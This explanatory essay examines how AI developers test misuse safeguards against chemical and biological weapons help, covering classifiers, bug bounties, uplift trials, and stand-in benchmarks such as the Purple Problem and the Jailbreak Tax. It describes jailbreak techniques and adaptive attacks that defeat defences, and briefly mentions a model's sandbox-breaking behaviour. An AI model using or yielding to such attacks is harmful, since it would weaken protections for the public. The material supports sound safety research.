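# Testing AI misuse safeguards before models can give real help with weapons

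## Why safeguards are tested before they are needed

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops people from getting harmful help from an AI model. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards against many kinds of misuse, including fraud and hacking. The strictest concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both began using CBRN safeguards on models they still judged too weak to give an amateur serious help with such a weapon. They had good reasons to start early, but early tests are hard to interpret because the danger the safeguards are meant to contain is absent.

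### The safeguards

An invented rule makes the parts easier to see. Suppose a company decides that its model must never explain how to bake bread.

The basic defence is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. A model trained to refuse bread recipes, for example, would tell a user who asks for a sourdough recipe that it cannot help. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every Claude model under a baseline set of protections that included this training. A model can also refuse only part of a request. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes this approach for dual-use requests, which can serve both honest research and weapons work. The model offers general understanding but holds back the practical steps. The bread model could explain why yeast makes dough rise but leave out the quantities and the oven temperature.

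A classifier safeguard is usually a separate model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. An input classifier checks the user's question. An output classifier checks the answer while the main model is writing it, and stops it if it starts to give forbidden instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combined the two, so that the input classifier also catches attempts to get a forbidden answer past the output classifier. Some newer classifiers are probes, small detectors that read the main model's internal activity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) developed probes for Anthropic's system.

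When a classifier flags a question, the system may pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. Its blocked questions go to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. Classifiers also err in both directions. The bread classifier might miss a recipe written in rhyme or block an innocent question about toast. The second error is called over-refusal, and it harms honest users.

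Account monitoring tracks what a user does over time, since a series of related questions might reveal more than any one of them. OpenAI's systems send suspicious biological activity to automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and the company can suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes monitoring classifiers that run after the model has answered. They perform better than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for them to finish, but they run too late to block the answer.

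### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, if a model refuses to give baking recipes, a user might ask for a story in which a grandmother teaches a child to make sourdough, gram by gram. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for sourdough, and universal if it also gets fully detailed recipes for nearly everything else in a bakery.

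Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect the attacker to be an amateur who needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues reason that amateurs need reliable answers, since they lack the knowledge to check them, and need specific detail for the vast majority of the steps. A jailbreak that works on only one question leaves the amateur stuck at the next. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an attacker who works for weeks or months and asks the model dozens of questions. Anthropic's CBRN safeguards therefore do not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to hide a single fact that anyone can look up.

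Red-teaming means deliberately trying to break a system to find its weaknesses. The red team may be the company's own staff, hired specialists or government testers. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, credit the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI with attacks on versions of their classifiers. A bug bounty opens the same work to outsiders and pays them for the flaws they find. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) explains that the practice is common in cybersecurity because the reward gives hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

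The bounty that Axios covered was unusual because it targeted a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The company now runs such a contest permanently. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* set the top payment at $35,000 and gave accepted testers free access to the company's latest model with its live classifiers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions and any jailbreak they find. This keeps successful attacks from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the questions were.

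### When weakness stops being the argument

Companies set out in advance, in written policies, when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, rested on if-then commitments: if a model exceeded a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company had to add stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the baseline protections AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, and the stricter set ASL-3. Under OpenAI's similar *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. Read literally, such a policy lets a company wait until a model reaches the threshold before building the safeguards.

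Below the threshold, the case for safety is simple because the model cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building structured arguments that an AI system is safe, calls this an inability argument. A red team works out how someone could cause a disaster with the model, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out the real plan. The argument requires that the model still fails these tasks after developers have trained it specifically on them. Because the argument doesn't rely on safeguards, jailbreaks can't undermine it, and it would hold even if the company removed every restriction and gave the model away.

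Failing a proxy task is good evidence that a model can't help with the real plan, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the real plan may demand much more. Once models start to pass, there can be a period when nobody can show whether they are dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and places its own models there for biology. By February 2026, they passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

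Once a company's model can give real help with weapons, the company can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated that once systems cross dangerous thresholds, developers would have to argue instead that nobody will use the systems' abilities to cause unacceptable harm, and would have to do so when the stakes are higher. That argument depends largely on safeguards. Evidence that safeguards work takes time to gather, so developers have to start gathering it while they can still show that their models lack dangerous abilities.

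Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, before any model required them. The plans included live classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid repair of newly found jailbreaks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early in 2025, had improved on some proxy tasks related to biological weapons but was still far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stricter protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It said it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before it might have to, and to start on the several rounds of improvement it expected to go through.

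Anthropic then ran a bounty to test the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not need them. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited applications for the contest, which was to run until 18 May 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers in place and moved the testers to it. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold at which the classifiers would be needed, though it had not determined that the model had done so.

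OpenAI reported a similar approach in June 2025. It had already applied early versions of its biological safeguards to models below its High threshold, such as o3, because it did not want to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI said these deployments helped it considerably improve its detection systems and fix problems in human review.

That is decent support for learning by use, but a company mostly learns from ordinary traffic how to treat ordinary people. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and by August 2026 had cut the number diverted to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own testing. This is a real reduction in false alarms. But a classifier that has screened questions from millions of honest users may have screened hardly any from people trying to build a weapon.

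Fable 5 also illustrates the main objection to acting early. Safeguards are certain to deny some help to patients trying to understand a lab result and students with a biology question, and this serves no purpose if the model turns out to be harmless. For this reason, Anthropic reserved the right in 2025 to lift the protections from Opus 4 if it proved to be below the threshold. Later events still favour starting early. In August 2026 Anthropic stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help beyond what that person could find anywhere else, and a company that had only then begun building classifiers would have been very late.

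Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to classifiers "at least as robust as" its initial ones. The first classifiers are now the minimum standard for protecting much stronger models, so the strength of the evidence from their tests matters more than it did in 2025.

### What an early test lacks

The most obvious limitation of early tests is that they use a less capable model. Testers who attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet could show that forbidden text got past the classifiers, but not that the text would have enabled an amateur to build a weapon, because Anthropic had assessed the model as well short of being able to give that much help. A good result with that model also doesn't guarantee that the same classifiers would withstand attacks on a more capable one.

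Tests usually leave out truly dangerous questions too. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten CBRN questions they called "non-infohazardous", meaning roughly that the information was safe to spread. The choice seems reasonable, because they had invited 405 outsiders. The real questions would have shown each of them what a weapon builder needs to ask, and the contest would have paid them to extract the answers. Standard question sets omit such questions for the same reason. Anthropic notes that two of them, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, leave out the questions most directly tied to the threats it worries about. Testers therefore use harmless or less harmful requests instead, and someone has to argue that the results also apply to the dangerous ones.

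Testers also differ from real attackers because companies invite, vet and pay them. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs partly for demonstrated ethical judgment, which is sensible but makes them unrepresentative of the people a safeguard is meant to stop. Payment also affects how people test. In another Anthropic contest, testers moved on to the next question as soon as an answer reached the passing mark, so nobody learned how much more they could have extracted. OpenAI says that most expert red-teamers know too little biology to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that most biologists have no experience of breaking models, so it pairs them for its most sophisticated tests.

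Some of these differences make a test harder on the safeguard than real life would be. Sharma and colleagues told their testers which answers had passed, feedback that a real amateur would not get. Developers can observe real attackers only after release. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven categories including biological misuse. These cases are closer to a field trial than any bounty is, but they include only the people Anthropic caught.

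### Blocking answers and preventing harm

A contest can show whether a safeguard blocks what its developers want blocked, at least for one model, one list of questions and one group of testers. Even this requires a clear goal, so the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins its five-step procedure with a plain statement of what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers the developer has in mind.

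Whether blocking those answers prevents harm depends on factors outside the classifier, including how attackers work and which other models they can use. Anthropic assumes that attackers need sustained guidance, but it concedes that someone might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out alone, and that its protection is weaker in that case. OpenAI expects that some developers will not take the same precautions, so someone blocked from getting help from one model may try another.

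A safeguard also has to be running, however well it did in testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not operate on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the contractors, but it also suggests that a lack of detected misuse is not strong evidence that a safeguard works, since here the filters were off.

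In May 2025 Anthropic described the possibility of AI helping people to obtain and use CBRN weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Sharma and colleagues also expected defences against universal jailbreaks to reduce real-world risk "once these risks become substantial". A jailbreak contest does not measure how much harm a block prevents, because that depends on how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

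## What uplift means and whether deployed models give it

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the other tools available. It depends on who gets the help, what they are trying to do and what they would have used instead.

Suppose the bread company's model loses its safeguards and writes out a flawless sourdough recipe. A professional baker gains nothing, and a beginner who owns a good cookbook gains very little. A beginner without a cookbook may gain a lot if the hard part of baking is knowing the quantities, but the recipe won't help anyone much if the hard part is judging the dough by touch.

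Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Everyone starts with some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and a model may add some of the missing ones. It can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it can't supply the centrifuges. Similarly, Anthropic says in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up work on them much more than work on nuclear and radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the materials.

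Measured uplift depends as much on the choice of alternative tools as on the choice of person. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic counts only the harm AI adds beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. A fixed date is useful because chatbots keep improving. If each company compared its newest model with its rivals' current ones, every company could truthfully report almost no uplift while all of them together made weapons much easier to build.

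Researchers can also underestimate uplift by giving all participants too much help at the start. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on written and computer-based work. For one long virology task, the researchers gave participants the published paper describing the method they needed. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measured uplift, because a model might have helped participants find the paper.

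A model can know a lot of biology without giving anyone much uplift. Human experts score about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic reports 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company considered well short of its danger threshold, had already scored 40 per cent. Both models score far above the experts, so the test can't show which of them would help a weapon builder. The test also supplies well-posed questions, which a novice would have to think of alone. A single dangerous fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, gives even less uplift, because it doesn't tell anyone how to make the agent.

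### "Crossed", "not crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

A model crosses Anthropic's 2025 threshold, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The newer version, CB-1, covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High designation for biology and chemistry is similar. It applies to models that can give a novice with basic training meaningful help that lets them create a known threat.

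Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for new kinds of weapon. A model would cross it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need. A model might therefore be dangerous when used by a novice and still fall below CB-2.

The word "significantly" is imprecise, so Anthropic quantified it in a trial of weapons planning. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Claude, while others had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25 per cent, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent (1.7 times as much), and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent (about 2.5 times as much). Anthropic had set the threshold for its stricter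 ASL-3 safeguards at 2.8 times the internet group's score.

Opus 4 fell short of that threshold, which was 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70 per cent. But the margin of error on Opus 4's score was 13 points either way, so the shortfall was too small to be conclusive. Outside red-teamers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. In May 2025, the company concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

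"Cannot be ruled out" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model has not crossed it if testers tried to get dangerous help and the model fell clearly short, and has crossed it if they have good evidence that it can give that help. Anthropic had neither result for Opus 4, so it protected the model as if it had crossed. The trial gave some reason to doubt that it had. Participants who used Opus 4 wrote much better plans than the internet group, but all of them made critical errors.

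OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Digital Trends, it treated the model as High and added safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. A High label therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has seen a novice succeed. The later GPT-5.6 family has the same label.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

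Models clearly help people write plans, which are easier to test than weapons. CSIS cites a study, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those with only the internet. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. For instance, if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 per cent succeeded with a model. That would still be a large difference, but only in people's ability to write a protocol.

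Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

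Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had models. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

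Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a tripling unlikely. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. However, the intermediate steps also suggest a benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the model group.

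This trial is the best public evidence on what novices can do with a model in a laboratory, but it is easy to read too much into its finding of "no significant difference". The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. The real rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It could therefore have missed an effect large enough to worry a security official.

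Some of the study's conditions also made success easier than it would be in a real attack, and others made it harder. Participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, they practised the stages separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But participants had only four hours of training in using models, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

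### Does a novice need a long conversation?

The laboratory trial is also relevant to the argument that universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind. Sharma and colleagues base this argument on three conditions for novice uplift: the model must answer reliably, answer the vast majority of questions, and give specific detail. They think a universal jailbreak effectively turns a protected model into an unprotected one because it can meet all three conditions at once.

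Rough arithmetic shows how much reliability matters. Suppose a project raises 30 questions, a single wrong answer ruins it, and the user can't spot mistakes. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is about 4 per cent (0.9^30). If each has a 99 per cent chance, it rises to about 74 per cent. Mistakes in real projects are easier to recover from, because a failed experiment at least shows that something went wrong. But participants in the laboratory trial could retry as often as they liked, and most still didn't finish.

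Models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The model group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show how to handle cells, while chatbots mostly describe it.

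Newer models still make errors of this kind. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card, a document published with each new model, reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and dose figures the model had guessed. People who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

One session could instead yield a plan good enough to carry out without further help. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had no confident view of how likely this was, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It argued that anyone with months to spend would gain far more by coming back for advice.

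In Anthropic's own planning trial, two days with Opus 4 were enough to raise scores two and a half times, which gives the objection some force. The laboratory trial also doesn't show that more conversation brings more success. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or several hundred each in total, yet the heaviest users were no more likely than others to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that extra prompts don't help, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

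The argument from the three conditions is strongest for a novice, who needs help at nearly every step and can't tell good help from bad. Two days of planning would leave most of the difficult work still to do. The argument is much weaker for a trained biologist who lacks one or two pieces of information. They can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and do the practical work without the model, so a narrow jailbreak might be all they need. Anthropic built its first classifiers mainly with novices in mind, but much of the newer evidence on uplift concerns trained people.

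### Where the newest models stand

The companies' statements about help for people with basic training have become more worrying since 2025, although they remain hedged.

| Model | Date | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High without definitive evidence (Digital Trends) |
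| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic said it potentially met the threshold, with high uncertainty |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic considered its uplift limited, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic treated it the same way, but found it difficult to be fully confident |

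Treating a model as having a dangerous capability is a decision about safeguards, and a developer can make it without testing whether the model has that capability. Anthropic's February report gives no planning-trial result for Opus 4.6 and repeats the one for Opus 4. The company says it saves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result might change which safeguards apply. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it leaves the public without a measurement for the models that matter most. Anthropic also names obstacles that another planning trial wouldn't remove. It doesn't know how skilled real attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and testers have to use stand-in tasks instead of the dangerous ones.

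Anthropic has been firmer about well-resourced attackers. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give them significant uplift, although it placed the model below CB-2. In August, it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Early testing assumes that models can't yet give real help, and these are the clearest statements from a developer that this no longer holds for its strongest models.

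Expert tests of the next model gave broadly similar results. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a harmful agent with the model, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

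MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, objects that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. With so few experts, one more chemist like the third could have changed the overall result.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, used a larger group. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card. Thirteen of the 16 people who worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have completed it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of its ideas. Mowshowitz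 agrees that the model falls below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have put it above.

These tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off or loosened, whereas the public gets a model with safeguards in place. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable, the public version, still diverts most biology research tasks to Opus 5. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, so it also needs safeguards. An ordinary user's uplift from these models therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

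Evidence from ordinary use gives some cause for concern. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had begun asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it the previous summer. According to Digital Trends, biology and terrorism experts later read some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved. Digital Trends also reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of several major chatbots.

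Accurate answers meet one of the three conditions for novice uplift, at least in some conversations. But nobody compared these users with people who had only a search engine, and the experts judged the text rather than what anyone could have done with it. The report is therefore good evidence that a deployed model released information its developer wanted to withhold, but much weaker evidence that the information brought anyone closer to a weapon.

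WDBO, a Florida news station, reports that unnamed users sought Claude's help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including work to make a virus more harmful. These cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. They show real demand for such help, but not how much the users gained.

It is no longer safe to assume in general that deployed models give no real uplift. That claim was reasonable for novices in mid-2025, at least for laboratory work, although models of that period already helped non-experts write better plans and may have helped them a little in the laboratory. Anthropic itself judges that the strongest 2026 models, used without safeguards, give significant uplift to trained or well-resourced people. It is still unknown whether those models would also get a novice through the laboratory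 work, because the one large trial used models that are now more than a year old.

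## Harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous requests

If an ordinary user's uplift depends on the safeguards, someone has to attack them to find out how well they work. Most testers use stand-in requests instead of dangerous ones, and some stand-ins resemble a real weapons question much more closely than others.

### Four kinds of stand-in

The stand-in least like a weapons question is an arbitrary output that researchers forbid, such as a single word. A computer can instantly check whether the model wrote it, and the word harms nobody.

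Researchers can also train a model to withhold harmless knowledge, such as arithmetic, then check whether an attack gets an answer and whether the answer is right. The ban on bread recipes would work for this kind of test. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) applied the idea by introducing three families of models that keep harmless secrets, so that researchers could try out ways of extracting information they already knew was there.

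Milder questions from the dangerous field are closer to the requests that safeguards are meant to block. Examples include the WMDP question set, the ten questions in Sharma and colleagues' contest and the eight in a later public contest. But a safeguard may be right to allow a mild question, in which case an answer doesn't show that the safeguard failed.

The closest stand-ins are confidential questions that experts write after working out what an attacker would need to know. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines a test that uses a set of misuse requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how much help it gives compared with the same model without safeguards. Testers can try the requests in any order and look for the easiest, which a real attacker following a plan could not do.

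| Stand-in | Example | What the test preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary forbidden output | Never write a certain word | The method of defence; a rule that a computer can check | The topic and any idea of harm |
| Harmless knowledge made forbidden | Refuse all arithmetic | A checkable answer; often the method of defence | The topic; usually the developer's own refusal training |
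| Milder questions from the field | Exam questions in biology | The topic; sometimes a checkable answer | The most dangerous content; sometimes a reason to refuse |
| Confidential expert questions | Questions drawn from an attacker's likely plan | The topic and the real safeguard | A simple answer key; scrutiny by outsiders |

No chatbot on the market refuses to write a colour word or do sums, so researchers who test rules against harmless tasks like these usually have to build the safeguard as well as write the questions. Their tests teach them about a method of building safeguards, and only indirectly about the safeguard on a particular product.

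### The Purple Problem

Researchers kept proposing defences against jailbreaks, and others kept breaking them. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried to find out which part of the defences was failing.

A defence can be divided into two stages. A developer first defines which outputs are unacceptable, through written rules or labelled examples, and then enforces that definition by training the model, screening prompts or checking answers. If a model gives away something dangerous, either the definition missed it or the enforcement failed. An ordinary jailbreak test doesn't distinguish between these failures.

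Kim and colleagues defined an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital letter, and safe otherwise. This definition can't be wrong, so every failure is a failure to enforce it.

They used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions on 17 topics that might prompt a model to use the word, and kept 285 for the final test. They tested three small open models, Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, each with about 7 billion parameters. Without a defence, the models avoided the word on only 11 to 15 per cent of the test questions.

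The main defence was fine-tuning (extra training) on pairs of answers with and without the word. A second version added examples of attacks to the training. Three other defences worked on the prompt. One reworded it, one put examples of refusals in front of it, and one rejected prompts that looked statistically unnatural. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the three models avoided the word, as a range from lowest to highest.

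| Defence | Ordinary questions | Attack built before the defence | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | – | 0–3.5 |
| Fine-tuning with examples of attacks | 99.3–100 | 100 | 0–8.7 |
| Rewording the prompt | 100 | 99.6–100 | 10.2–37.5 |
| Examples of refusals | 100 | 0–100 | 0–6.7 |
| Rejecting unnatural prompts | 100 | 100 | 0–24.2 |

Four of the five defences look excellent until someone who knows how they work attacks them. For example, training models on attacks stopped all new attacks of the same type, but when Kim and colleagues reran their automated search on the retrained models, it found attacks that nearly always worked.

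The defences did make the attacker work harder. On Llama-IT, the search took about 100 steps against the original model, more than 500 after fine-tuning, and 2,300 after training on attacks. The attackers could also see the models' internal workings, which outsiders attacking Claude or ChatGPT cannot, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a commercial system in 2026. The more lasting lesson is that a defence can block every attempt that uses an older attack and almost none that use an attack designed to defeat it.

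One simple defence solves the Purple Problem. A program can search each finished answer for the word "purple" and withhold any answer that contains it, however the prompt is worded. The main drawback is that users have to wait for the check.

Kim and colleagues then used this kind of output filter on DecodingTrust, a published safety benchmark that measures toxic language with an automatic detector. They filtered the answers with the same detector, and measured toxicity fell to zero for all five models, from 41 per cent for GPT-4. Scores on a reading test did not change. The zero scores do not account for toxic language that the detector misses.

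A bad definition can also make a filter block too much. HarmBench, another benchmark, has its own classifier for harmful answers. When Kim and colleagues used that classifier as a filter, it rejected 64 per cent of one model's answers to the reading test.

### Why failure tells us more than success

If a defence fails to stop a model from writing "purple", the cause can't be a vague rule or mislabelled examples. To prevent help with weapons, a developer has to decide what counts as help as well as enforce the rule. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that when methods fail on the easy rule, there is serious doubt that they will work on complicated ones.

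A defence that fails on a harmless task might still work on weapons questions. Companies put far more work into refusing those questions than Kim and colleagues put into blocking the name of a colour, and a defence might use features of dangerous biology that have no counterpart in a single word. But after such a failure, the developer should have to show that the defence does better on the harder rule against helping with weapons.

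Success on the easy rule is much weaker evidence. The word filter is the only perfect defence in the study, and it would be nearly useless against weapons instructions, which a model can phrase in many ways. Rewording can get around even the colour rule. When asked what red and blue make, one fine-tuned model replied that they make a colour intermediate between the two, which passes the test but gives the user most of what they asked for. The output classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 also check the answer, but they have to classify it by meaning, and the definition they use can be wrong.

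Researchers have used artificial problems in this way before. For years, they tested image classifiers against tiny changes to the pixels. Real attackers could make larger changes, but a classifier that failed this test was clearly not robust, and the exact limit on the size of the changes let researchers compare defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that work on language models needs similarly well-defined problems, because "harmful" has no formal definition and researchers can't reliably measure progress against it.

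They also present the opposing view, that researchers are right to drop toy problems and study real attackers. The history of image classifiers partly supports this view, since even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Still, researchers can use a toy problem to rule out bad defences with little effort, even if they never solve it.

An experiment at OpenAI compared harmless and harmful goals more directly. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason before they answer. In the harmless version, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while an attacker who controlled part of the prompt tried to make it answer "42" instead. The attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

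In the harmful version, an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to get information relevant to a misuse request. More reasoning gave little protection, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to how success was defined, rather than to robustness on harmless tasks failing to carry over to harmful ones. The attacker often removed the malicious purpose from the request. The model then answered a question it was allowed to answer, but the grader compared the reply with the original request and counted the attack as a success. On this account, the models had not broken their rules, so the harmful test was a poor measure of how well they enforced those rules.

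The result was less ambiguous with human attackers. Forty red-teamers needed an average of 11 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between barely differed. More reasoning therefore helped against people too, but fell far short of stopping them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust.

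### The Jailbreak Tax

The Purple Problem tests whether a model outputs forbidden text. An attacker who wants instructions also needs them to be correct, and a jailbreak may make the answer less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues needed questions with known answers and a version of the model that would answer them freely. Ordinary mathematics and biology questions met both conditions, but models don't normally refuse them, so the researchers used three methods to make models refuse.

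The simplest safeguard was a standing instruction not to answer mathematics questions. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, refused more than 99 per cent of them, while the smaller 8B version refused only about 70 per cent.

They also fine-tuned the 8B and 70B models on questions paired with refusals, using 8,790 examples for mathematics and 9,998 for biology. Both models then refused about 95 per cent of the mathematics questions.

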